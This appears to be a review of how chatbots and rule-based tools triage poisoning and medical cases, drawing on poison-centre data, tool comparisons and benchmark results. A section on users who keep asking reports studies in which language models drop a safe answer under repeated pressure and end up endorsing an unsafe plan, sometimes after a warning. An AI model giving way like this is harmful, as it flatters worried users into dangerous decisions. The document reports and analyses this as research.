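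For a third patient with an identified method, the alert appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal clinical details such as laboratory results and vital signs. Seven scenarios are too few to show how alerts generally vary with risk, and the alert is separate from the written advice, which was too relaxed in only 1 of 64 responses to clear-cut psychiatric cases. But messages about overdoses are full of drug names, strengths and times, and those details might suppress an alert in the same way. A developer should therefore check every message for intent separately from the rest of the triage, and test that check with and without the medical detail.

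### Should a chatbot assess an exposure at all?

Poison centres in California and New Jersey say that a chatbot can't assess an individual exposure. The California rule of thumb, in Lassen News, is that anyone whose question starts with "I accidentally took…", "My child ate…" or "Is this toxic?" should call the poison centre first. Its list of reasons to call includes a child swallowing toothpaste. Diane Calello, who runs the New Jersey centre, praised an AI platform for referring a pregnant woman there, because "a poisoning isn't a trivia question with a single answer". In Rutgers' account, her colleague Liam McLoughlin tells families not to rely on AI-generated answers. A centre in Virginia takes the same position in WVAX's *Blue Ridge Poison Center*.

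A caller to a poison centre gets more than information. According to the National Academies, staff also make follow-up calls and notify the hospital when they refer a patient there. Other health workers are no substitute for poison-centre staff. *A Survey of Primary Care Offices* asked 100 US offices how they would handle calls about poisoning and similar emergencies without a poison centre. In 82.5% of responses, the office would have sent the patient to an emergency department or told them to call 911. For a child who had swallowed an unknown pill, 92 of the 100 offices would have done so.

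Software can assess some exposures, though, and the US poison centres' own association offers a tool that does. In *AI Medical Diagnosis*, an early warning against using ChatGPT for poisoning advice, the association directs readers to this online tool, Get Help, which recommends what to do about an individual exposure without a person answering. Experts wrote the tool's algorithm and keep it up to date, so offering it is consistent with a narrower objection to unchecked answers.

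The opposing view is that a chatbot should answer harmless cases directly, because automatic referral takes specialists away from people who need them. Noovo Info reports that French poison centres, overwhelmed since July, are considering how to stop AI tools from recommending a call every time. Some services staffed by people already hand over only some of their callers. In *Medication-related calls received by a national telenursing triage and advice service*, Australian nurses transferred 3.3% of 25,744 callers straight to the poison centre and advised home care for 55.4%. Many of those callers had ordinary questions about medicines, so 3.3% is not a suitable target for a chatbot that answers questions about exposures.

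This view depends on the chatbot recognising a harmless case. "She ate a berry" and "he had some of my vitamins" sound mild, but the berry may be deadly nightshade and the vitamins may contain iron. The French complaints could also deter people who need advice, and Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, warns that they should not discourage anyone who really suspects a poisoning from seeking it.

The California rule is right for the berry and the vitamins but wrong for the crayon. A developer could ask toxicologists to list products and amounts that never require a call. The assistant would answer directly when it had confirmed that an exposure was on the list and the person had no symptoms. In an emergency, it would tell the person to go to hospital or call an ambulance. It would hand other exposures to a poison centre unless a checked dose calculation had settled them. The language model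 would then have to identify the product, which is easier than judging from memory whether it is harmless.

### When the handover fails

Poison advice services differ by country, and an otherwise correct referral is useless if it gives the wrong phone number. The US number, 1-800-222-1222, reaches a local centre from every state but doesn't help callers in the UK or France. France has eight centres and Canada has five, according to CAPCCT's *About* page. In the UK, members of the public call NHS 111, because the national poisons service advises only health professionals. Non-clinical call handlers following an algorithm answer NHS 111 calls, according to *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022).

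The assistant should take phone numbers from a checked table, not from the model's memory, and should ask where the user is if it doesn't know. The user's language is a poor guide to location, since someone writing in French may be in Paris, Brussels or Montreal.

Some people can't phone, perhaps because they are deaf, have no credit, or are hiding from a violent partner. Others fear they won't be understood, and the assistant can tell them how to ask for an interpreter. HRSA, the US health agency behind the Poison Help line, offers interpretation in 161 languages. The assistant can also direct people in the US to PoisonHelp.org or to webPOISONCONTROL, the online tool that Poison Control offers as an alternative to calling. Someone who can use neither the phone nor these sites, and whose exposure is still uncertain, should go to an emergency department.

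For those who do call, the assistant can write a few lines to read aloud, giving the product, its strength, the largest possible amount, the time of exposure, and the patient's weight and symptoms. This shortens the call and means a frightened parent doesn't have to remember it all.

### Do people follow the advice?

People follow advice to stay at home more reliably than advice to go to hospital. *Compliance with poisons center referral advice and implications for toxicovigilance* matched a year of calls to the New Zealand poison centre with emergency department records. Nakubulwa and colleagues did a similar study of NHS 111 in London, and *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* did one of an Australian helpline. *Telephone Referral to a Paediatric Emergency Department* followed 330 Swiss children.

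| Service | Went to the emergency department when told to | Stayed away from care when told to |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand poison centre | 76% | 99% |
| Swiss helpline, children | 75% | Not reported |
| Australian helpline, adults 45 and over | 69% | 78% |
| NHS 111, London | 43% | 81% |

The London figure for hospital advice understates how many people sought care, because it counts anyone who saw an out-of-hours family doctor instead as not complying. Even so, about a third of those sent to an emergency department had no further recorded contact with any service. The New Zealand figure for staying away covers only emergency departments, so it misses people who went to a family doctor. The New Zealand row is still the most relevant, because only that service specialises in poisoning.

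None of these figures come from chatbots. But if users respond to a chatbot as the New Zealand callers did to the poison centre, false reassurance will keep almost every poisoned person at home, while correct urgent advice will get only about three-quarters of them to hospital. After telling someone to go to the emergency department, an assistant should therefore ask whether they can leave now, because they may have no car, have other children asleep upstairs or be afraid of the bill. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite evidence that callers comply more when the advice matches what they expected, so someone who was planning to go to bed needs a clear reason to go to hospital instead.

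### Users who play down the facts or keep asking

A worried person may want to be told that they can safely do nothing. Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark playing down the symptoms to half of their prompts. In borderline cases, where experts accepted either of two adjacent triage levels, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% without it. The remark made no significant difference in clear-cut urgent cases. Exposures with an uncertain dose are more like the borderline cases.

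The researchers instructed the chatbot to choose a disposition even if it would normally ask questions first. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that ChatGPT Health is meant for longer conversations with follow-up questions. Those questions would help with missing facts, but a longer conversation also gives the user more chances to argue.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations. Each began with an unsafe belief about health. In the next four messages, the user cited personal experience, then friends and family, then articles or videos, and finally demanded agreement. The models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9% of first answers, 58.5% of second, 39.0% of third and 75.7% of fifth. The rate dropped in the third answers mainly because many had become too vague to reject the belief. Of the conversations about symptoms and whether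 to seek care, 91% contained at least one unsafe answer.

One case concerned taking two products that both contain paracetamol. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave three safe answers and then agreed with the user, despite an instruction not to give in. Across all models, such an instruction reduced unsafe agreement from 58% to 44%. Many unsafe answers included a warning but then gave practical help with the unsafe plan.

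A second experiment found much less drift. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, asked five open models 500 medical questions and challenged their correct answers once with a false claim. The models gave in 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% when the false claim was in the original question. The choice of models can't explain the gap between the two experiments, because GPT-OSS-120B, which was in both, gave in to 0.4% of the challenges here but agreed with the unsafe belief in 35% of its MedPRESS answers. Ping and colleagues disputed medical facts, whereas the users in MedPRESS wanted approval for something they planned to do, much like a parent who asks a third time whether they can skip the hospital. MedPRESS also counted a warning followed by permission as unsafe.

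Neither experiment included the strongest current models, which may keep their correct answers more often when challenged. GPT-5.4-Mini did best in MedPRESS, with 22% unsafe answers. Developers still shouldn't rely on the model alone to keep a correct answer. When Ping and colleagues put the correct answer in the model's instructions, it abandoned that answer after 6.3% of challenges, compared with 7.8% without those instructions.

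A safer design keeps the facts and the disposition in a separate program. After each message, the model extracts any new facts, and the program changes the disposition only if those facts justify it. If the user reports finding four of the tablets under the sofa, the program can change a child's disposition from hospital to home. It doesn't change the disposition because the child's cousin did the same and was fine, or because the user claims to be a doctor. In Ping and colleagues' experiment, claiming to be a doctor more than doubled the odds that a model would abandon a correct answer. When a user only repeats the question, the assistant should repeat the disposition in one line and ask whether anything has changed.

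The assistant must still accept corrections, or an early misreading of a label would send a family to hospital unnecessarily. If a user reports six missing tablets but changes this to "maybe two" right after a recommendation to go to hospital, the assistant should ask how they know. A recount of the packet is a good reason to lower the estimated dose. Without a good reason, the assistant should keep six as the largest possible amount.

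## What automated poison triage tools have achieved

Two free online tools triage exposures using fixed rules that experts wrote, without a language model, so their advice changes only when the facts change. Software of this kind has been available to the US public since the end of 2014. webPOISONCONTROL belongs to the National Capital Poison Center, a non-profit that stopped answering phone calls in March 2025 and now helps people only online. PoisonHelp belongs to America's Poison Centers, whose 53 member centres still answer the phone.

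### How the two tools work

A parent using webPOISONCONTROL enters the child's age, the route of exposure and the product, which the tool can identify from a barcode or the code stamped on a pill. The parent then enters the amount, the child's weight if it matters, the time since the exposure and any symptoms. Half of users get an answer within 2.3 minutes, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *About webPOISONCONTROL*.

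The tool contains more than 3,000 sets of rules, each for one ingredient. A set includes a threshold by age or weight, expected minor symptoms, symptoms that need medical attention, and a risk window, after which someone who still feels well is unlikely to become seriously ill. National Capital Poison Center's *Help and FAQs* applies the worst-case rule by advising users who can only estimate to guess high for the amount and low for the weight.

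PoisonHelp asks for much less. Associations Now's *Poison Control Group Launches Online Hotline* (2017) describes a product search followed by a few questions about age, route and symptoms. The association hoped to reach parents who were too embarrassed to tell a stranger on the phone what their child had swallowed. A feature list by Chary, Reid and Litovitz, in *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call* (2026), shows how the tools differ:

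| | webPOISONCONTROL | PoisonHelp |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for amount and weight | Yes | No |
| Asks which symptoms | Yes | Only whether there are any |
| Routes | Mouth, skin, bite or sting, eye, inhalation, injection, and combinations | Mouth, skin, bite or sting |
| Possible dispositions | Home, poison centre, emergency department | Home, poison centre |
| Follow-up | Automated emails; advice can change with new symptoms | None |
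| Chat with a specialist | No | Yes |

PoisonHelp has no question about the amount, so a toddler who licked one iron tablet gets the same answer as a toddler of the same age who swallowed ten, if both seem well. Its advice to stay home is safe only if the product is harmless in any amount that person is likely to have taken.

webPOISONCONTROL accepts only accidental exposures to a single product, in people aged 6 months to 79 years who are not pregnant. The product may have several ingredients, but a child who has got into two different medicines needs a phone call. The site directs anyone with danger signs to 911 and, after self-harm, advises immediate evaluation by a clinician. No clinician monitors the cases, according to National Capital Poison Center's *Terms of Use (Triage app and tool)*.

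### The first 9,256 cases

*webPOISONCONTROL* (Litovitz, Benson and Smolinske, 2016) analysed a year of cases that the public entered into the tool of that name from February 2015. The tool was narrower then and accepted only cases where the person had swallowed something and had no symptoms. Three-quarters of the cases involved children under six. The tool advised 73.3% of users to stay at home, 24.5% to call a poison centre and 2.1% to go to an emergency department.

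A toxicologist checked every case and found that the tool had followed its rules and calculated correctly each time. Human specialists are less consistent. But the check didn't test whether the rules were safe. That depends on what happened to the people who stayed at home, and the researchers learned the outcomes for fewer than a third of them.

Of the 6,787 cases kept at home, 2,118 (31.2%) had any follow-up. In that group, 82.3% had no effect, 10.4% had a minor effect and 1.4% had a moderate one. Nobody reported a major effect or a death. Twelve people went to an emergency department and then went home. Hospitals admitted another two, an eight-year-old whose heart raced after taking an attention-deficit drug and an adult whose blood pressure rose after taking thyroid hormone.

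Finding no major effects among these 2,118 people rules out only a rate above about one in 700, even if they were typical. The other 4,669 may have had different outcomes. A parent whose child is in intensive care may not answer an automated email, though a parent whose child is well may not either. If one in 1,000 of the missing cases had ended in serious harm, that would be about five people, and the published result would be the same.

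Litovitz and colleagues reply that poison centres followed up a similar share, 30.0%, of comparable phone cases. That is a fair answer to anyone who holds the tool to a higher standard than the phone, but both records still lack follow-up for the remaining cases. Specialists can also choose to ring back the callers who worry them most, whereas the tool's follow-up data come only from users who respond. The researchers also did not know how many of the users directed to call ended up in hospital.

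The tool has since grown, but follow-up has barely improved. In *2020 webPOISONCONTROL data summary*, Reid, Johnson-Arbor and colleagues (2022) counted 156,202 cases in 2020, with follow-up for 33.3% of those first kept at home. They report no deaths and 17 major outcomes, or 0.01% of all cases. Only about 27% of cases had a known outcome, and among those the rate of major outcomes was about 0.04%, or one in 2,400. Neither figure is an error rate, because a major outcome is evidence of under-triage only if the tool had advised staying at home. The larger uncertainty is that 26.7% of all cases were potentially toxic exposures with no known outcome.

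### The same 800 cases by phone and online

Chary and colleagues compared two tools, webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp, with a poison centre on 800 low-risk cases and presented the results at a toxicology conference in Boston in 2026. Toxicologists entered each case into both tools. The poison centre had kept 93% of these people at home, but webPOISONCONTROL would have kept 62% at home and PoisonHelp 17%.

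| Poison centre's advice | webPOISONCONTROL: home | Hospital | Call | PoisonHelp: home | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home (740 cases) | 496 | 9 | 235 | 137 | 603 |
| Hospital (60 cases) | 3 | 5 | 52 | 1 | 59 |

Measured against the centre's advice, webPOISONCONTROL under-triaged 3 of the 60 hospital cases (5%) and PoisonHelp under-triaged 1 (1.7%). With only 60 cases, the true rates could be as high as about 14% and 9%. This scoring counts "call the centre" as a safe answer for someone who needs hospital, which seems reasonable here because all 60 people had spoken to a centre and been sent to hospital. If only "hospital" counted as correct, webPOISONCONTROL would fail on 55 of the 60 cases and PoisonHelp on all of them.

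The over-triage rate depends far more on how one counts a call:

| Over-triage among the 740 people kept at home by the centre | webPOISONCONTROL | PoisonHelp |
|---|---|---|
| A call counts as a safe answer | 9 (1.2%) | 0 |
| A call counts as over-triage | 244 (33%) | 603 (81%) |

PoisonHelp looks almost perfect by the first count, but so would any tool that gave everybody the hotline number. By the second count, it comes fairly close to over-triaging everybody.

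PoisonHelp missed fewer hospital cases mainly because it told fewer people to stay at home. Of the 138 people it gave that advice, the centre had sent one (0.7%) to hospital, compared with 3 of 499 (0.6%) for webPOISONCONTROL. On these small numbers, advice to stay at home was about equally reliable from either tool.

Chary and colleagues reviewed the possible misses and judged that the centre had over-triaged two of webPOISONCONTROL's three. They judged that the third needed only a non-urgent psychiatric evaluation, which is odd because the set was meant to exclude self-harm. PoisonHelp's possible miss was recommending home care for a toddler who had swallowed an object. Doctors discharged the child after an X-ray showed the object in the lower abdomen. Only the X-ray could have shown where it was, so the centre may well have been right to refer the child.

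Only webPOISONCONTROL sent another nine people to hospital, and some of these apparent errors look like defensible caution. Five of the nine had taken a double dose of a medicine. Two were adults who had taken opioids and had no naloxone, the opioid antidote, within reach. One had splashed a caustic product in an eye, and one had swallowed a trace of a substance with no known safe dose.

Reviewing only the disagreements can raise a tool's score but cannot lower it. Some of the 496 people whom both the centre and webPOISONCONTROL kept at home may have needed hospital, and this comparison would count them as successes.

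Which tool is better depends heavily on those few disputed cases. Suppose again that a needless hospital trip counts as 1 unit of harm, a quick call as 0.05 and a missed poisoning as 50. If all four possible misses were real, webPOISONCONTROL's advice on the 800 cases would cause about 173 units of harm and PoisonHelp's about 83. If none were real, the totals would be about 23 and 33, and webPOISONCONTROL would be the better tool. A developer comparing two assistants would need many more hospital cases to keep a few disputed ones from deciding the result.

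The two tools differed more clearly in how many cases they settled without a call, with webPOISONCONTROL settling 513 of the 800 and PoisonHelp 138. Chary and colleagues conclude that PoisonHelp is better suited to referring minor cases to a poison centre and webPOISONCONTROL to managing them itself. But National Capital Poison Center has seen no measurable effect from webPOISONCONTROL on call volume, because many of the tool's users would not have called anyway.

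### Why the agreement statistics look poor

Chary and colleagues also report *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of how far two raters agree beyond chance. As *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* defines it,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. webPOISONCONTROL scored 0.22 against the poison centre, and PoisonHelp 0.03.

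These figures match the case counts only if one merges "hospital" and "call" into a single category, "not home". webPOISONCONTROL and the centre then agree on 496 home cases and 57 not-home cases, or 69.1% of the 800. Because both recommended home for most people, chance would produce 60.5% agreement, so kappa is (0.691 − 0.605) ÷ (1 − 0.605), or 0.22.

Kappa gives every disagreement the same weight. The tool was more cautious than the centre in 244 of webPOISONCONTROL's 247 disagreements and 603 of PoisonHelp's 604. The low kappa scores therefore mostly reflect cases where the tool told people to call and the centre kept them at home, so they are little help in estimating the risk of leaving a poisoned child untreated.

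The usual correction to kappa makes this worse. When one category dominates, as home does here, kappa can be low even if two raters nearly always agree. Researchers therefore often add the *prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK), which for two categories is 2*P*ₒ − 1. webPOISONCONTROL scored 0.38 and PoisonHelp −0.51. But anyone choosing a triage tool by its PABAK could pick the most dangerous one. A tool that told all 800 people to stay at home would score 0.85 while missing all 60 hospital cases, whereas one that told them all to call would score −0.85 and miss none.

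*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting agreement separately for each category, so that a good overall score can't hide failure in a rare but important one. For triage, it is simpler to report under-triage and over-triage separately, with the underlying counts.

### Limits of the comparison

Chary and colleagues arrived at the 800 cases by removing the harder ones from a set of 1,274. They excluded 152 people already on their way to hospital, 135 cases of self-harm and 96 involving several substances. Most of the other exclusions were for age, pregnancy or an unknown substance. webPOISONCONTROL does not accept most of these cases anyway, so the comparison tested it only on the kinds of cases it is designed to handle. A chatbot has no entry form to screen out the excluded kinds of cases, so it will get questions about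 all of them.

PoisonHelp had no such advantage. It doesn't cover exposures through the eye, by inhalation, by injection or by more than one route, which made up 180 of the 800 cases. Even if it advised calling in all 180, it kept only 138 of the other 620 people at home, or 22%. The lack of a question about dose is a likelier explanation than these gaps in coverage for how often it advised people to call.

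Toxicologists are also unusually good users, because they can tell products apart and are unlikely to enter pounds in a field meant for kilograms. Real users in the 2016 study complained that they couldn't find their exact product. The cases came from a single site, and referral habits differ between centres, so a more cautious centre would have agreed with the tools more often.

Reid and Litovitz both belong to the National Capital Poison Center, which lists the comparison among its own work in *Our research*. People with a stake in webPOISONCONTROL therefore judged whether its three possible misses were real. They published the counts, so readers can ignore that judgement and use the 5%. The centre is now studying the clinical impact of online triage, which could show what happened to patients as well as whether two sources of advice agreed.

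### What fixed rules can and cannot take in

Fixed rules give the same advice whenever the facts are the same, and a toxicologist can trace any answer back to a threshold and the reason for it. The rules are also easy to correct. When experts said during the pilot that some thresholds were too low, the developers raised them, and every later user got the new advice.

webPOISONCONTROL's rules contain two thresholds for many ingredients, one for the public and an often higher one for poison-centre staff. The same dose can therefore lead to a phone call for a web user and to home care for a caller. This probably explains some of the 235 people whom the tool told to call and the centre kept at home. The lower public threshold makes sense, because a specialist can question a doubtful account while the tool has to accept the numbers as typed.

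Users can't change such a tool's advice by arguing with it, but they can enter different facts. In the pilot, 7.7% of users entered a case again, for example with a slightly different dose. Some were probably curious what the advice would be if the person had swallowed twice as much, while others may have wanted a more comforting answer.

Rules written for one country can also be consistently wrong in another. About 14% of the pilot cases came from outside the United States, including 363 from the UK, where the paracetamol threshold is lower. The terms of use now state that the content is for the United States only.

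Information that a tool's questions don't cover is a harder problem. Koh and colleagues contrast algorithms with the judgement of specialists, who can take account of a frightened caller or a two-hour drive to hospital. Developers can write rules for some of these factors if they anticipate them, as webPOISONCONTROL's handling of opioids without naloxone suggests.

In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency Physician Collaboration With a Nurse Triage Phone Line*, doctors reviewed 15,196 general telephone triage calls that nurses had assessed with decision-support software. They lowered the urgency in 34% of calls and raised it in 10%. The calls covered all kinds of illness, and a doctor's disagreement doesn't prove that the software was wrong. But if poisoning calls are similar, making a rule-based tool less cautious across the board would reduce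 some over-triage while putting the cases it already under-triages in more danger.

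## How symptom checkers and language models perform on general triage tests

*Symptom checkers*, programs that triage illness in general, have a longer test record than the two poisoning tools. A user enters symptoms, and the program suggests possible causes and where to seek care. Researchers began testing symptom checkers in 2015 and later gave many of the same cases to language models.

### Symptom checkers and their users

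The 2015 test used 45 *vignettes*, or short written cases. Fifteen were emergencies, 15 needed an ordinary doctor's appointment, and 15 needed only self-care. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, two doctors labelled each case independently and then discussed their disagreements, and another researcher typed the cases into each tool. Most later studies have used the same procedure.

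*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* tested 22 apps on the same vignettes in 2020 and found that they chose the right level of care in a median of 56% of cases, compared with 59% in 2015. The apps had also become less cautious. The 2015 tools made 2.8 over-triage errors for every under-triage error, but by 2020 the ratio had fallen to 1.1, and the apps missed more than 40% of emergencies.

Laypeople did about as well overall as symptom checkers. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults with no medical training judged 61% of the vignettes correctly, while 15 symptom checkers averaged 58%. The symptom checkers detected more of the emergencies (81%) than the laypeople did.

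The most recent review to compare symptom checkers, language models and laypeople is by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. It covers 19 studies. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90% for individual symptom checkers, from 58% to 76% for language models, and from 47% to 62% for laypeople. The averages for each level of urgency show more:

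| Correct level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Urgent | 53.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models recommended an ordinary doctor's visit for most cases, so they identified nearly everyone who needed one but almost no one who could have stayed at home. Only four of the 19 studies tested language models, mostly GPT-3 and GPT-4, so these figures are out of date. Kopka and colleagues found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of the studies, mainly because researchers had invented clear-cut cases that real users seldom bring.

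A more recent review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (October 2026), found only four eligible studies, all of rule-based tools. In *Symptom checkers* (2026), Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues argue that testing a tool on vignettes, or on patients who have already reached a clinic, cannot show how it performs at home. They propose recruiting people before they fall ill and having them record each episode of illness and the care they used.

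### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

The Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, just after OpenAI launched it on 7 January. The test, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Doctors wrote two versions of each scenario, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, which made 60 vignettes. The researchers then varied four details in each vignette: the patient's race and sex, whether someone had made a misleading remark about the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. Each detail had two options, so each vignette had 16 variations and the test produced 960 responses.

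ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care. Three doctors had independently set the reference labels, using published guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and for these the results were worst at the two ends of the scale:

| Reference label | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | 65% over-triaged |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | |
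| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% under-triaged |

The 52% comes from 33 responses about just two emergencies. Of these, 28 were about an asthma attack and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had used his inhaler four times without relief. One version of his case included a slightly raised carbon dioxide level, which can mean that a person having an asthma attack is getting tired. ChatGPT Health noted this but still advised care within 24 to 48 hours, partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences".

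All five missed cases of ketoacidosis came from the version with laboratory results. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department every time it was given only his symptoms. When it was also given his results, it sometimes called a normal potassium level reassuring or described the ketoacidosis as mild, though even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. Four of the five misses involved a Black patient, but this could easily be chance because there were only eight responses for each race, and race had no significant effect in the study as a whole.

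In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none of 128 emergencies. Adding these responses to the 64 in the main test would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies that look dramatic but did worse when the danger lay in what would happen next. This matters for poisoning because someone who feels well three hours after a paracetamol overdose can still become seriously ill.

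The over-triage was mostly mild, since most of these responses recommended a scheduled appointment and none sent the patient to an emergency department. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of home-care cases when the message left out test results, and 34% when it included them. In one case, a 24-year-old had had a sore throat for three days. All 16 responses correctly advised staying at home when the message included a negative test for strep bacteria. Without that test, 13 of 16 advised seeing a doctor, often to get one. Few people have such a test at home, so the higher rate is closer to what users would see.

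For the other 30 vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels, and 96% of responses matched one of them. Where both the emergency department and a visit within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable, ChatGPT Health recommended the later visit 73% of the time.

*ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection about follow-up questions. The objection is a fair criticism of the cases that described only symptoms, but a weaker defence in the asthma case with measurements, because the message already contained the warning sign and ChatGPT Health had noticed it. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the chatbot would be unlikely to do better with real users, because they leave out symptoms.

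### Does the answer format explain the failures?

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney suspected that the multiple-choice format had caused many of the errors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) began with an asthma case of their own. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers rose from 0 to 25 with the same change, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

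An early version of their paper concluded that natural conversation rescues triage. They withdrew that general claim after testing six models on the 60 original vignettes, where free answers did worse:

| Format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
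| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Much of the 50% reflects how the researchers scored the answers. The scale has no level for "today" between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours". In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check his blood sugar and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The two language models that judged the answers often scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". About 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.

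This gap in the scale is a serious defect when the question is about a poisoning. The paracetamol antidote works best in a period that falls entirely between "now" and "within 24 hours", so a tester who gives "go this afternoon" and "see someone tomorrow" the same score can't tell safe from dangerous advice.

In May 2026 some of the same researchers looked inside three small open models to find where the answer format has its effect (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*). They gave each model the same cases with and without multiple-choice instructions at the end. Asking for a letter answer lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in Gemma 3 4B but raised it by 10 points in the larger Gemma 3 12B and by 7 in Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B difference could be due to chance.

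The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise cases in which emergency care was an accepted answer. A probe using activity from the case description ranked one of these cases above one of the others at least 95% of the time, whichever format followed. At the last position before the answer, this fell to about 87% in Gemma 4B, 80% to 84% in Gemma 12B, and 50%, the rate expected by chance, in Qwen. Features of the network that respond to medical text were active during the case description but inactive just before the model chose a letter, when most of the activity related to the answer instructions.

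These results suggest, but don't prove, that the models pick up how urgent a case is and that the format affects how they turn this into an answer. The urgency signal weakened about as much before free-text answers as before letter answers, so the weakening alone can't explain why the two formats gave different results. When the researchers directly altered the format-related activity in Gemma 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

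A simpler experiment showed that the order of answer options can lower a model's measured accuracy. Gemma 4B often chose "within weeks" for patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level of care, its accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, close to the 72% it achieved in free text.

### How much of the finding survives

The evidence does not support the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies, mainly because it covers only two medical conditions. The 16 variations of each vignette are also close copies, so the 64 responses contain far less information than responses to 64 different emergencies would.

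The multiple-choice format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors, though. With the original prompt and the same four answer letters, the six models in the replication sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 variations. The replication used only one of those variations, but ChatGPT Health got that one wrong too. A weakness in ChatGPT Health itself or in the model behind it, a version of GPT-5-mini, is a more likely explanation.

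The asthma case without measurements is harder to judge. The six models chose the emergency department in no more than a third of runs in any of the four formats. Either they all underestimate the urgency of the case or the reference label is too strict. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues thought a visit within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate, whereas the three Mount Sinai doctors had agreed on the emergency department. Without the two asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 5 of 32 responses (16%), all five about the same patient.

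The over-triage finding has drawn less criticism, but it is based on only four scenarios. Larger tests are needed to determine how under-triage and over-triage vary with urgency.

### AcuityBench

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines 914 cases from five public collections, including the Mount Sinai vignettes, patients' messages to their doctors, and questions from an online medical forum. Twenty emergency physicians labelled most of the cases, with five rating each one. They largely agreed on 450 cases. On another 217, their agreement was close to chance, and the researchers analysed these separately. The remaining cases kept their original labels.

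Twelve models answered each case twice, once by choosing a level of care and once in an ordinary conversational reply. GPT-4.1 then judged how much urgency the reply conveyed. Its judgements matched those of two human raters about as often as the raters matched each other. These are the results for five of the models on the 527 cases with one clear label:

| Model | Chosen level: over-triage | Chosen level: under-triage | Conversation: over-triage | Conversation: under-triage |
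|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation than when they had to choose a triage level. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational answer was less urgent 91% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model when it had to choose a level, but it under-triaged a quarter of cases in conversation. A common mistake in emergencies was to suggest contacting a doctor or going to urgent care first and list the reasons for emergency care further down.

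Errors also varied with urgency. When the models had to choose a level, they over-triaged between 13% and 84% of home-care cases and under-triaged between less than 1% and 34% of emergencies. Two of the weakest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, made almost no errors on cases that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but only because they chose that level for most cases.

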